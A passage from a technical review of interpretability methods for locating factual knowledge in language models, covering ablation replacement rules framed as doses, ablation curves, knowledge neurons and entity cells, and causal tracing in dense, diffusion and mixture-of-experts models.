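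Different replacement values may give similar results for heads and MLPs partly because removing these components breaks the model whichever value is used. Under one of the two ranking methods, the sets in the Gemma models were more than 90 per cent MLPs, and ablating one task's set damaged performance on the other tasks about as much as on its own.

That explanation does not fit the other study, where the damage was selective and so the models were still working. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most and replaced their values with those from a matched problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on other tasks of the same kind (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) and by 2.5 per cent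 on tasks of other kinds. Han and colleagues report similar results when they used zeros or means as the replacement values.

Three differences probably explain why these studies found agreement and the earlier ones did not. Both removed a small or moderate part of the model, while a search for a sufficient circuit replaces nearly all of it. Both measured accuracy, which is less sensitive than the loss that Li and Janson measured. Finally, zero and mean ablation do almost the same thing to a neuron that is silent on most prompts, because its average activation is near zero. No study has varied these separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

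### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the rules on one numerical scale. They start from a pair of prompts with opposite answers, x and x′, and a component whose output is a single number, such as a neuron. The midpoint and the contrast of the pair are

m = (A(x) + A(x′)) / 2

Δ = A(x′) − A(x)

Fixing the component at a value v on prompt x then amounts to a dose

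λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 sets the component to its normal value, −1 sets it to its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither answer. In the worked example, the outputs are 6 and 4, so the midpoint is 5 and the contrast is −2.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Resample | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resample | 4 | −1 |
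| Zero | 0 | −5 |

The second route in the example fails at a value of 3, which is a dose of −2. Zero ablation goes well past that point, and the other replacements don't reach it. The experiments give conflicting results because they apply different doses, and the researcher didn't choose the dose in any of them.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, where m is the pair's midpoint and Δ is its contrast, so it is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation gives a dose of 2(m − mean)/Δ. This averages to zero over a balanced set of prompts, but a pair with a small contrast can receive a very large dose because Δ is in the denominator. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues found had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw the replacement from a prompt with the same answer, which changes almost nothing, or from one with the opposite answer, which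 gives a full swap. An average over these draws hides that hardly any of them remove the signal without inserting another.

### Opposition that looks like repair

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to question self-repair. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it was true or false. They took the true statements from a public collection of facts and made a false version of each by swapping in another answer of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs it classified correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

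In each model, one or two neurons did much of the work. When the researchers gave these core neurons their values from the opposite statement, the margin for the right verdict fell by 53 to 57 per cent. They then set the core to a series of doses and measured, at each dose, how much a later component contributed to the verdict. Inside the range from −1 to +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

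contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope for that component. A component with a positive γ passes on the core's signal, while one with a negative γ counteracts the core and is what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight.

Suppose a later neuron has an own part of 0.5 and a slope of −1. It lowers the margin by 0.5 in the intact model (λ = 1) and raises it by 0.5 when the core is at the midpoint (λ = 0). On the straight-line account, the neuron was opposing the core all along, and the ablation removed what it was opposing. A researcher who compares these two runs would probably still call the neuron a backup, because it starts to support the answer once the core is gone.

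Two runs can't show whether a backup responds linearly to the core's signal or stays flat until the signal falls below some level and then rises, so the test needs doses in between. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses (+1, 0 and −1) and then ran two more, at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9 per cent of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. The slope also tended to be steeper where the component's weights aligned with the core's output, and this alignment can be measured without ablation.

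There is good evidence that many of these components already respond to the core in the intact model. The evidence for how common counterweights are is weaker, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates by their effect on words such as "true" and "false". They acknowledge that five doses can't rule out every gentle curve. The five doses also don't rule out a real backup, which would contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

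A high rate of apparent self-repair is not evidence of redundancy unless the answer also survives the ablation. Suppose a core component adds 4 to the margin for "Paris", a counterweight subtracts a quarter of whatever the core adds, and nothing else contributes. The margin is 3. Ablating the core also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls by 3, to zero. Because the core contributed 4, the model seems to have repaired a quarter of the loss, even though it has no second way to reach "Paris".

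### How far the dose analysis carries to facts

Judging a statement is a different task from recalling a fact, because "Paris" is already in the prompt and the model only has to answer "true" or "false". The same one or two core neurons serve hundreds of unrelated statements, so they can't be where the model stores any one of them. In Llama, the core neuron promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", which suggests a late step that outputs a judgement made elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues found largely separate components for different question formats, so the components that counteract this neuron may play no part when the model completes "The capital of France is".

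The formula also applies to open questions, but these have thousands of possible answers, and the dose depends on which rival answer the researcher picks. Suppose that the component outputs 6 for France, 4 for Italy and 5.5 for Spain. Fixing the output at 5 gives a dose of 0 between France and Italy. Between France and Spain, the midpoint is 5.75 and the contrast is −0.5, so the same value gives a dose of −3. A replacement that is neutral between "Paris" and "Rome" can therefore be far from neutral between "Paris" and "Madrid". Ahmad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their linear model, in which each later component receives its own dose when there are more than two answers. Whole heads and layers are harder still to handle because their outputs are vectors, and a replacement may not lie on the line between the outputs for two prompts.

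The choice of replacement rule should hardly matter for a neuron that responds to only one fact or subject. If a neuron outputs 6 on prompts about France and 0 on nearly all others, the midpoint is 3, the contrast is −6, and zero ablation gives a dose of −1. Mean ablation gives nearly the same dose because the mean is close to 0, and so does resampling almost any value. The choice matters most for components that are active on every prompt and vary only slightly with the fact.

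It is not yet known whether counterweights account for apparent self-repair in factual recall. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task with two people, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. But that task also takes its answer from the prompt. A simple, direct test on facts would be to move a component in steps from its value for France to its value for Italy and check whether the suspected backup responds in proportion or only beyond some level.

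### Which rule to use

| Question | Rule | Prompts for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model still answer if someone deletes this component? | Zero | None needed |
| Does the model need the information that this component carries about the fact? | Mean, with optimal as a check | The same question about many other subjects |
| Does this component decide between two particular answers? | Resample from a matched prompt | The same question about the rival subject |

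Zero ablation is the right rule for planning a deletion, and later methods that switch off individual weights also use it. But losing a fact under zero ablation is weak evidence that the network has no other route to it, because the ablation can break other routes. The checks on control facts and perplexity matter most with zero ablation.

Mean ablation takes little compute and is usually adequate for testing what information a component carries. If the answer disappears when the component is replaced with its mean, it is worth finding the optimal constant. If the answer disappears under the optimal constant too, a badly chosen constant is a less likely explanation, though still possible for an individual fact, because the constant is optimal only on average over the prompts. With resampling, a researcher should draw many replacements and report how often the answer survives, because the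 average margin can differ from the margin in every individual draw.

Testing two or three replacement rules takes little work compared with finding the components, and comparing the results is informative. If the model still gives the answer when a component is set to its mean but not when it is set to zero, the rest of the model probably needs that component to run normally, and there may be another route to the fact. If the model gives the answer under every rule, this shows only that it can do without the component. When the results differ, the component's value on the prompt, its average and its values for a few rival subjects are usually enough to calculate how much each rule changed the component and explain the difference.

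## Removing components in growing numbers

After choosing the score and the replacement rule, a researcher can remove more and more components and plot the score against the number removed. Unlike a set of single removals, this plot, called an ablation curve, can show that the network still answers correctly without one component but fails once ten are removed.

### Drawing the curve

1. Measure the intact model's score, such as the margin of "Paris" over the best wrong answer.
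2. Ablate each component on its own and rank the components by how far the score falls.
3. Remove the top component, then the top two together, then the top three, and measure the score each time.
4. Repeat the removals in many random orders.
5. At every step, also ask the model about control facts, such as the capital of Germany.

Dividing each score by the intact network's score makes every curve start at 1. The random curves show the effect of removing a given number of components regardless of which ones, and the control curve shows whether the removals also impair recall of other facts.

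Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, drew such a curve for an image classifier with 22,720 components. They ranked the components by how much more they mattered for pictures of chain-link fences than for other pictures. Removing the top eight cut accuracy on fences from 66 to 20 per cent and left overall accuracy intact.

### Summary numbers

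The area under the curve is the average score as the share of components removed rises from none to all. The half-loss point is the number or share of components removed when the score first falls to half or less. The gap is the area under the average random curve minus the area under the ranked curve.

The table gives these numbers for five small networks, each with four components and an intact margin of 8. In the additive network, the components contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the margin. In the concentrated network, one component contributes all 8. The series, parallel and paired networks work as before, with a margin of 8 when they give the answer and 0 when they fail.

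| Network | Margin after 0 to 4 removals | Removals to half loss | Area, ranked | Area, random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.406 | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| Concentrated | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Series | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Parallel | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Paired (average) | 8, 8, 2.7, 0, 0 | 2 or 3 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0 |

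The concentrated and series networks have the same ranked curve, although their spreads are 1 and 4. Only the random curve separates them.

The random curve can also give a rough idea of how the components behind a fact are connected in a larger network. Suppose that only a few of many thousand components matter to the fact, and a researcher removes a share f of all of them at random. A fact that needs all of s components (in series) survives with probability (1 − f)^s. A fact that any one of r components can supply (in parallel) survives with probability 1 − f^r. The average curve reaches half loss at 50 per cent removed for a single component, 16 per cent for four in series, 0.7 per cent for a hundred in series and 84 per cent for four in parallel. These figures assume that the rest of the model keeps working, which real models don't do when a large share is removed.

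### The effective number of components

Another summary uses only the single removals. If e is the fall in the score when a researcher ablates one component alone, then

effective number = (sum of |e|)² / (sum of e²)

Dividing the square of the summed effects by the sum of their squares gives 8² / 18, or 3.56, for effects of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and 64 / 64, or 1, for effects of 8, 0, 0 and 0. When all the effects are equal, the result is the number of components. The series network, where removing any one component has an effect of 8, therefore gets 32² / 256 = 4, which is its true spread.

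The formula fails when components are redundant. In the parallel and paired networks, removing any single component has no effect, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Noise tends to hide this in real measurements by making every effect slightly different from zero. If the effects of 1,000 components are purely normally distributed noise, the formula gives about 640, so a fact with perfect backups appears to be spread over hundreds of components.

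Noise can also make a fact that depends on one component look widely distributed. If one component has an effect of 8 and 10,000 others have effects of 0.01 due to noise, the effective number is 108² / 65, or about 179. A researcher should estimate the noise from repeated measurements, set any effects smaller than that to zero, and report no effective number if no effects remain.

### What the shapes suggest

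An early collapse means the answer depends on at least one of the top few components. Those components may be enough to recall the fact, or they may include a bottleneck in a much longer chain. A steady slope suggests that many components each add a little to the margin. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests that the model has spare routes and fails once the last one is removed.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found a plateau of this kind outside factual recall. They studied how language models grade text, for instance on grammar, and why the verdict changes when the prompt asks for a yes or no instead of a rating from 1 to 5. In four models, they ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the grade, then replaced their values one after another with values from a corrupted prompt.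 Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to some number of replacements and then collapsed completely. The most fragile task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy often fell as soon as they replaced the top connection.

Yes-or-no verdicts withstood the removal of more components than ratings did, which Feldhus and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundant pathways. Another possible explanation is that a choice between two answers can lose more margin before it changes than a choice among five neighbouring ratings can.

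They also tracked the expected rating (the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities), which collapsed just as abruptly. So the plateau isn't due only to the threshold in accuracy. But probabilities can flatten too, and it would take a curve of logit differences to show whether the underlying signal stayed intact along the plateau.

### Joint effects and missed backups

Comparing the loss from removing several components together with the sum of their single losses gives a more direct test.

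| Comparison | Likely arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss equals the sum | Independent contributions | Additive: 8 against 8 |
| Joint loss is larger | The components can replace one another | Parallel: 8 against 0 |
| Joint loss is smaller | The components depend on one another | Series: 8 against 32 |

The comparison only works with a score on which independent contributions add up, such as the logit difference.

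The same comparison shows why ranking components by single removals goes wrong. Suppose that A and B are interchangeable, and either one supplies 6 points of a margin of 8. C supplies the other 2, and another 100 components do nothing for the fact. Removing C alone lowers the margin by 2 points, and removing any other component alone has no effect. The ranking therefore starts with C and orders the rest arbitrarily, so the second of A and B is removed, on average, at about the 70th step. Halving the margin then appears to take about 70 components, although removing A and B is enough. Ranking the remaining components again after each removal would reveal B's effect only after A was removed.

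### Fitting additive effects to random groups

Removing random groups gets around part of this problem, because some groups contain both A and B. Shah and colleagues use the idea in a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They remove a random share of the components, record the margin, and repeat this many thousands of times. A linear regression then finds the constant b and the weights w that best predict the results:

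predicted margin = b + sum of w over the components that remain

They removed a random 5 per cent of their image classifier's components 100,000 times and used the fitted weights to predict the effect of new random removals. The predicted and actual margins had a correlation of 0.65, against 0.34 for predictions that added up single-removal effects. The correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 predicting the text of simple stories and 0.66 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. None of these tests involved asking a model to recall a fact.

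In the example above, removing random groups of 5 per cent of the components gives C a weight of about 2 and gives A and B about 0.3 each, because A matters only in the 5 per cent of cases where B is missing too. Ranking by these weights puts A and B straight after C, so the curve collapses at the third removal instead of the 70th. The weights still greatly underestimate the loss from removing A and B together, which is 6 rather than the predicted 0.6. Redundancy among three or more components is harder to detect, because out of 100,000 random groups, about 250 contain both members of a given pair but only about 12 contain all three members of a given trio.

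No additive regression can fit some arrangements. The four components of the paired network play identical roles, so the regression must give them equal weights. It therefore predicts the same loss from removing A and B as from removing A and C, even though the first removal does no harm and the second erases the answer.

The fit also gets worse as the share of components removed moves away from the share used for fitting. For a smaller image classifier, weights fitted at 10 per cent had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results at 10 per cent, 0.70 at 12.5 per cent and 0.68 at 15 per cent. Shah and colleagues suggest that a simple sum may not be expressive enough. Redundancy would produce this kind of drift, because in the example, doubling the share removed to 10 per cent doubles the weights of A and B.

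### When the whole model fails first

Removing many components also damages everything else the model does. Shah and colleagues warn that a model missing too many components no longer represents the original. Removing 15 per cent of the components sharply lowered the accuracy of their two ResNet classifiers, but not that of a vision transformer.

Zeroing a handful of whole MLPs can be enough to reduce a model's accuracy on factual questions to chance. Feldhus and colleagues identified a set of components that their models use for judging, and as a control they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. In Qwen2.5-7B, each random set contained one head and nine of the 28 MLPs. Zeroing these sets lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge from 78 per cent to an average of 20 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. Zeroing the judging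 set lowered accuracy only to 48 per cent.

In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing two random MLPs lowered accuracy on the same questions from 88 to 63 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points over three draws. The damage depends heavily on which MLPs a draw includes, so three random orders are far too few for a reliable curve for random removal.

An ablation curve is evidence about a particular fact only until control facts begin to fail, which tends to happen after fewer removals with zero ablation. If the model still answers "Paris" at that point, none of the sets tried so far erases the fact selectively. The collapse that follows is evidence about the model in general.

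### Knowledge neurons

The idea that a fact depends on a few neurons became prominent in 2022, when Dai and colleagues argued that a fact can be traced to between two and five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They scored each neuron by adding up its influence on the correct answer's probability as its activation rose from zero to its normal value. Zeroing the top-scoring neurons made the correct answer less likely and left other tokens largely unaffected. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe and re-examine the knowledge neuron claim in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*

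The low count is partly due to the search method. In the version Niu and colleagues ran, the search keeps only neurons that score highly on a minimum share of the prompts, and the researcher adjusts that minimum until two to five neurons remain. The search could therefore return a handful of neurons even for a fact that depends on hundreds.

Editing these neurons also seldom changes the answer. Niu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found one neuron linked to plural words such as "these". Zeroing it made plural words less likely, but editing such neurons overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. For facts, they cite a 2023 evaluation in which the method changed the answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Making a model give a chosen new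 answer is harder than making it lose the old one. Still, these results resemble the early part of an ablation curve, where the score has dropped but the answer has not changed.

### Entity cells

The strongest recent case for very few neurons is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, from April 2026, which concerns everything a model knows about one entity. The researchers took 200 popular entities, including people, places and films, and used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, standardised its activation against 399 general prompts, and computed

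stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation of the activation

The neuron with the highest stability is the candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these candidates were in the first six layers.

The researchers suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the recall score for Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test that required a substantial loss specific to the cell's own entity and no general breakdown. The cell for Paris passed, but the one for Italy did not.

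They then tried to restore knowledge using a single cell. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the internal vector of an average entity, and set the cell to an amplified version of its usual value. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included the start of a correct answer in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent when the researchers used another entity's cell or none. They acknowledge that the success rate is probably optimistic, because they chose the best of nine amplification factors, up to 200, for each entity.

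This is much more selective than the knowledge neurons were, but multiplying a neuron's output by −3 is not the same as removing the neuron. Suppose a cell outputs 6 for its own entity and 0 for others. Zeroing it gives it another entity's value, which is a dose of −1. Multiplying by −3 sets it to −18, which is a dose of −7. The cell then adds the opposite of its usual signal to the residual stream, which could block a backup as well as remove the cell's own contribution. The dose of −1 is therefore the appropriate test of whether the model needs the cell.

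Later layers still have to supply the spouse or the birthplace, so the experiment also does not show that the facts are stored in the cell. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes the cells as access points to distributed circuits, which makes a cell look like a bottleneck in a series network.

Some cells may respond to a word more than to an entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same cell, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activations at that word. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell as the correct spelling, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts, so the cells can't just be matching a string of letters.

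The effect is much weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama-3.1-8B and in Mistral-7B, 40 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and injection worked for only 5 of those 40. In OLMo-7B, injection worked for 23 of 37, but suppression also damaged recall for the control entity. The failures don't show that knowledge of those entities is widely spread. The test suppresses only one neuron per entity, so a model with two interchangeable cells could fail it, as would a model with hundreds of small contributions.

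## Measuring spread by restoring components in a corrupted run

Causal tracing restores components in a run that noise has corrupted, whereas ablation curves come from removing components from a working model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to argue that a limited range of middle layers recalls a fact. However, a trace can be broad or faint for reasons unrelated to how widely the fact is spread.

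### The three runs

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle", needs three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
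3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the subject again but resets one vector, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. The later layers then continue from there without further interference.

The three probabilities of "Seattle" give two quantities:

total effect = P clean − P corrupted

indirect effect = P restored − P corrupted

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a grid of indirect effects, called the trace. Averaging the grids of many facts gives the average indirect effect at each token position and layer.

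### What the traces showed in 2022

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalls. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them.

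The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Next, they restored a vector while holding the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact at the subject's last token and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

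Their appendix is more informative about spread, because it reports that restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers. The 6.6 points came from restoring ten adjacent MLPs at once, so the evidence for a localised fact applies to a block of ten layers, a fifth of the model.

The averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best block separately for each fact, the probability rose by about 15 points, more than twice the effect at the best fixed place. Picking the maximum can inflate the effect by chance, but some facts do peak elsewhere. For one prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. If ten facts each depended on a different layer, their average trace would show a tenth of the effect at each of ten layers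 and look spread out, even though no single fact was. It is safer to measure the spread of each fact's trace and then average those measurements.

Niu and colleagues found that the two-stage division between early MLPs and late attention is not stable. They report that many traces of individual facts do not show it, and that the problem remains after averaging. Averaging can also hide differences between predictions. When Saynova and colleagues averaged over a mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses, the result looked like the trace of recall alone.

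### Turning a trace into a number

Three summaries of a trace are useful. The peak height is the largest indirect effect, preferably as a share of the total effect. The width at half height is the number of places whose effect is at least half the peak. Entropy uses all the places. After setting negative effects to zero, the researcher divides each effect by their sum to get a share p, and computes

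H = −(sum of p ln p)

effective number of places = e^H

If n places have equal effects, the effective number is n. Halving every effect in the trace halves the peak height but doesn't change the width or entropy.

The small networks from earlier sections illustrate what these summaries measure. The corrupted run has lost all four components, and the researcher restores one at a time. The table gives each effect as a share of the intact margin.

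| Network | Effects of restoring A, B, C, D | Peak | Width | Effective number | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.375, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.375 | 3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Series | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 4 |
| Paired | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 2 |

The measures work when the components' effects add up. In the parallel network, the width is 4 because there are four copies, so it measures redundancy and overstates the spread. In the series network, the spread is 4 but the trace shows no effect, so in a real model the entropy would describe only noise.

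What the researcher restores also matters. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers add, so if one MLP writes "Seattle" into the vector at layer 15, the vectors at layers 16, 17 and 18 contain it too. If the researcher restores whole vectors, a broad band may show only how many layers the information passes through before attention reads it. Width and entropy are more meaningful when the researcher restores the outputs of MLPs and attention heads.

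### Restoring against removing

The traces are blank because restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, while removing it tests whether it is necessary, a difference Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The next table shows the results of both tests for single components and for all six pairs.

| Network | Single restorations that bring the answer back | Single removals that erase it | Pairs that bring it back | Pairs whose removal erases it |
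|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Parallel | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Paired | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Single restorations and single removals together distinguish the series network from the parallel one, but neither detects either route in the paired network. Restoring components in pairs reveals both routes, A with B and C with D.

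Real networks also have depth. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component that combines A and B and passes the result to the output. Both tests always find this component, whether it needs both inputs or only one, so researchers can learn little about earlier components from a strong effect near the output. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring two connections is enough to bring back the answer, because restoration needs only a cross-section of the circuit, but a researcher who corrupts everything else has to leave three intact.

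### The window problem

Restoring ten adjacent layers together makes the effects large enough to see, but it also widens the trace. Meng and colleagues plotted the effect of restoring layers l − 4 to l + 5 at layer l. Suppose that only the MLP at layer 20 holds the fact. The plot would then show the full effect at ten layers, from layer 15 (whose window covers layers 11 to 20) to layer 24 (whose window covers layers 20 to 29), because all ten windows include layer 20.

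The table extends the example to facts stored in equal shares across several adjacent layers. It assumes that the layers' effects add together and that these layers are far from both ends of the model.

| Layers that hold the fact | Peak | Width at half height | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 21 | 25.6 |

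With a window of ten layers, the measured width is practically the same for a fact stored in one layer as for a fact spread over ten. Entropy distinguishes the two cases better, though it never falls below ten positions. The peak is lower only when a fact is spread over more than ten layers.

Repeating the trace with smaller windows shows whether one layer holds the fact or several do. If one layer holds it, the width of the peak shrinks with the window, from ten to five to three to one. If ten layers hold it equally, the width stays at about ten and the height falls, reaching a tenth of the total effect when the researcher restores one layer at a time. Such small effects may disappear into the noise. They also may not be additive. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers together gives a more pronounced peak than summing their separate effects. That would happen if the layers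 worked only in combination, or if the answer's probability barely changed until the restored evidence was strong enough.

Restoring a window of layers also shifts where the effect peaks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that a window of ten centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 is cut off at the edge and restores only layers 1 to 5. Restoring more layers usually has a larger effect, so facts seem to be concentrated around layer 5. With smaller windows, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

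Hase and colleagues used a window of five layers on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They counted a fact as concentrated if, in its trace, no more than three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. Only 74 of 652 facts passed. But a fact held in a single middle layer would fail this test, because all five windows that include that layer would show the same effect. If effects were this even, a fact held in a single layer could pass only if it were in the first two or last two layers, which fewer than five windows include. Real effects are less even, so other facts can pass too, but the low count is poor evidence that most facts are widely spread.

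### Whether a weaker peak means wider spread

A peak can be weak because the fact is spread over many places, each with a smaller effect, but the corruption method alone can also make it several times weaker. A weak peak is therefore not enough to show wide spread. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 hardly stood out, even though the model and the facts were the same. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Li and Janson's trained constant also changed the peak while the weights stayed the same.

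One way to see this is to write

peak = s × r

where s is the share of the fact's contribution inside the best window and r is the share of the restored signal that survives until the answer. A peak of 0.2 could mean that the window contains a fifth of the contribution and all of the signal survives. It could equally mean that the window contains everything and four-fifths of the signal is lost on the way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives one reason for such a loss: a value saved from the clean run may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. It recommends combining patching with ablation and with control interventions that patch unrelated states.

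This matters for the most direct recent claim about spread. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can read in both directions. It paired Llama 3 8B with the diffusion model LLaDA 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Dream 7B, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights. With noise as the corruption and a restoration window of ten layers, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token in all four models. The peak was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models.

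Traces tend to be sharper for facts that a model recalls confidently, so lower confidence alone might have explained the difference. Park and Jo therefore grouped facts by the probability that the model assigned to the right answer in the clean run. Within each group, they compared the heights of the peaks as a share of the total effect.

| Probability in the clean run | Llama | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
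|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The gap persisted in all nine groups. LLaDA reached 18 to 57 per cent of Llama's peak, and Dream 41 to 72 per cent of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is "genuinely spread across more layers and positions".

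The comparison rules out confidence as the whole explanation, but it does not establish wider spread. It compares peak heights, which would also fall if every effect in the trace shrank by the same factor, leaving width and entropy unchanged. Noise flowing back into the restored position could plausibly cause such shrinkage. The subject's last token can attend only to earlier tokens in an ordinary model, but in a diffusion model it can also attend to later tokens, which have attended to the corrupted subject. Park and Jo note a related effect, in which the eight masked tokens they append to each prompt can alter the vectors at the subject. They also kept only the facts each model answered correctly, so the groups match in confidence but contain different facts.

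LLaDA's low peaks suggest that something besides spread over layers is involved. Llama and LLaDA each have 32 layers, so if a fact were spread evenly over all of them, a window of ten would contain 31 per cent of its contribution. LLaDA's peak was only 14 to 23 per cent in seven of the nine groups. If effects added up and the whole restored signal survived, spreading the fact over more layers could not push the peak that low. Spread over several tokens, or components that work only together, could explain the low peaks and would support Park and Jo's conclusion. Loss of the restored signal or the flat part of the probability scale could also explain them, but would not support that conclusion.

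Comparing the width and entropy of the traces at matched confidence, on facts that both models in a pair recall, would give better evidence. Park and Jo also zeroed ten-layer blocks of MLPs at the subject's last token in the two diffusion models, and the layers that mattered most were largely the same as in the traces. Repeating this removal experiment in Llama and Qwen would also help, because it would show whether the diffusion models depend less on any one block.

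### Tracing single experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Restoring such a layer's output restores all the chosen experts together, which creates the same problem within one layer as restoring a window of several layers. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer per token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of eight.

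For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. They corrupted the subject of each fact with noise, then measured how much restoring a component raised the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong answer.

In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring a single expert in that layer raised it by 0.46, or 51.4 per cent as much, which was clearly more than restoring other experts active on the same prompts did. Inserting the expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect, so its output carries something specific to the fact. The rescue was only partial, though, and the right answer never became the model's first choice.

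In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the difference by 0.46. The chosen expert contributed only 0.10, less than other active experts did. Together, the two experts the router picked outperformed random pairs from the same layer by 0.30. The pair is therefore the relevant unit at that layer, though it is also everything the layer uses for that token.

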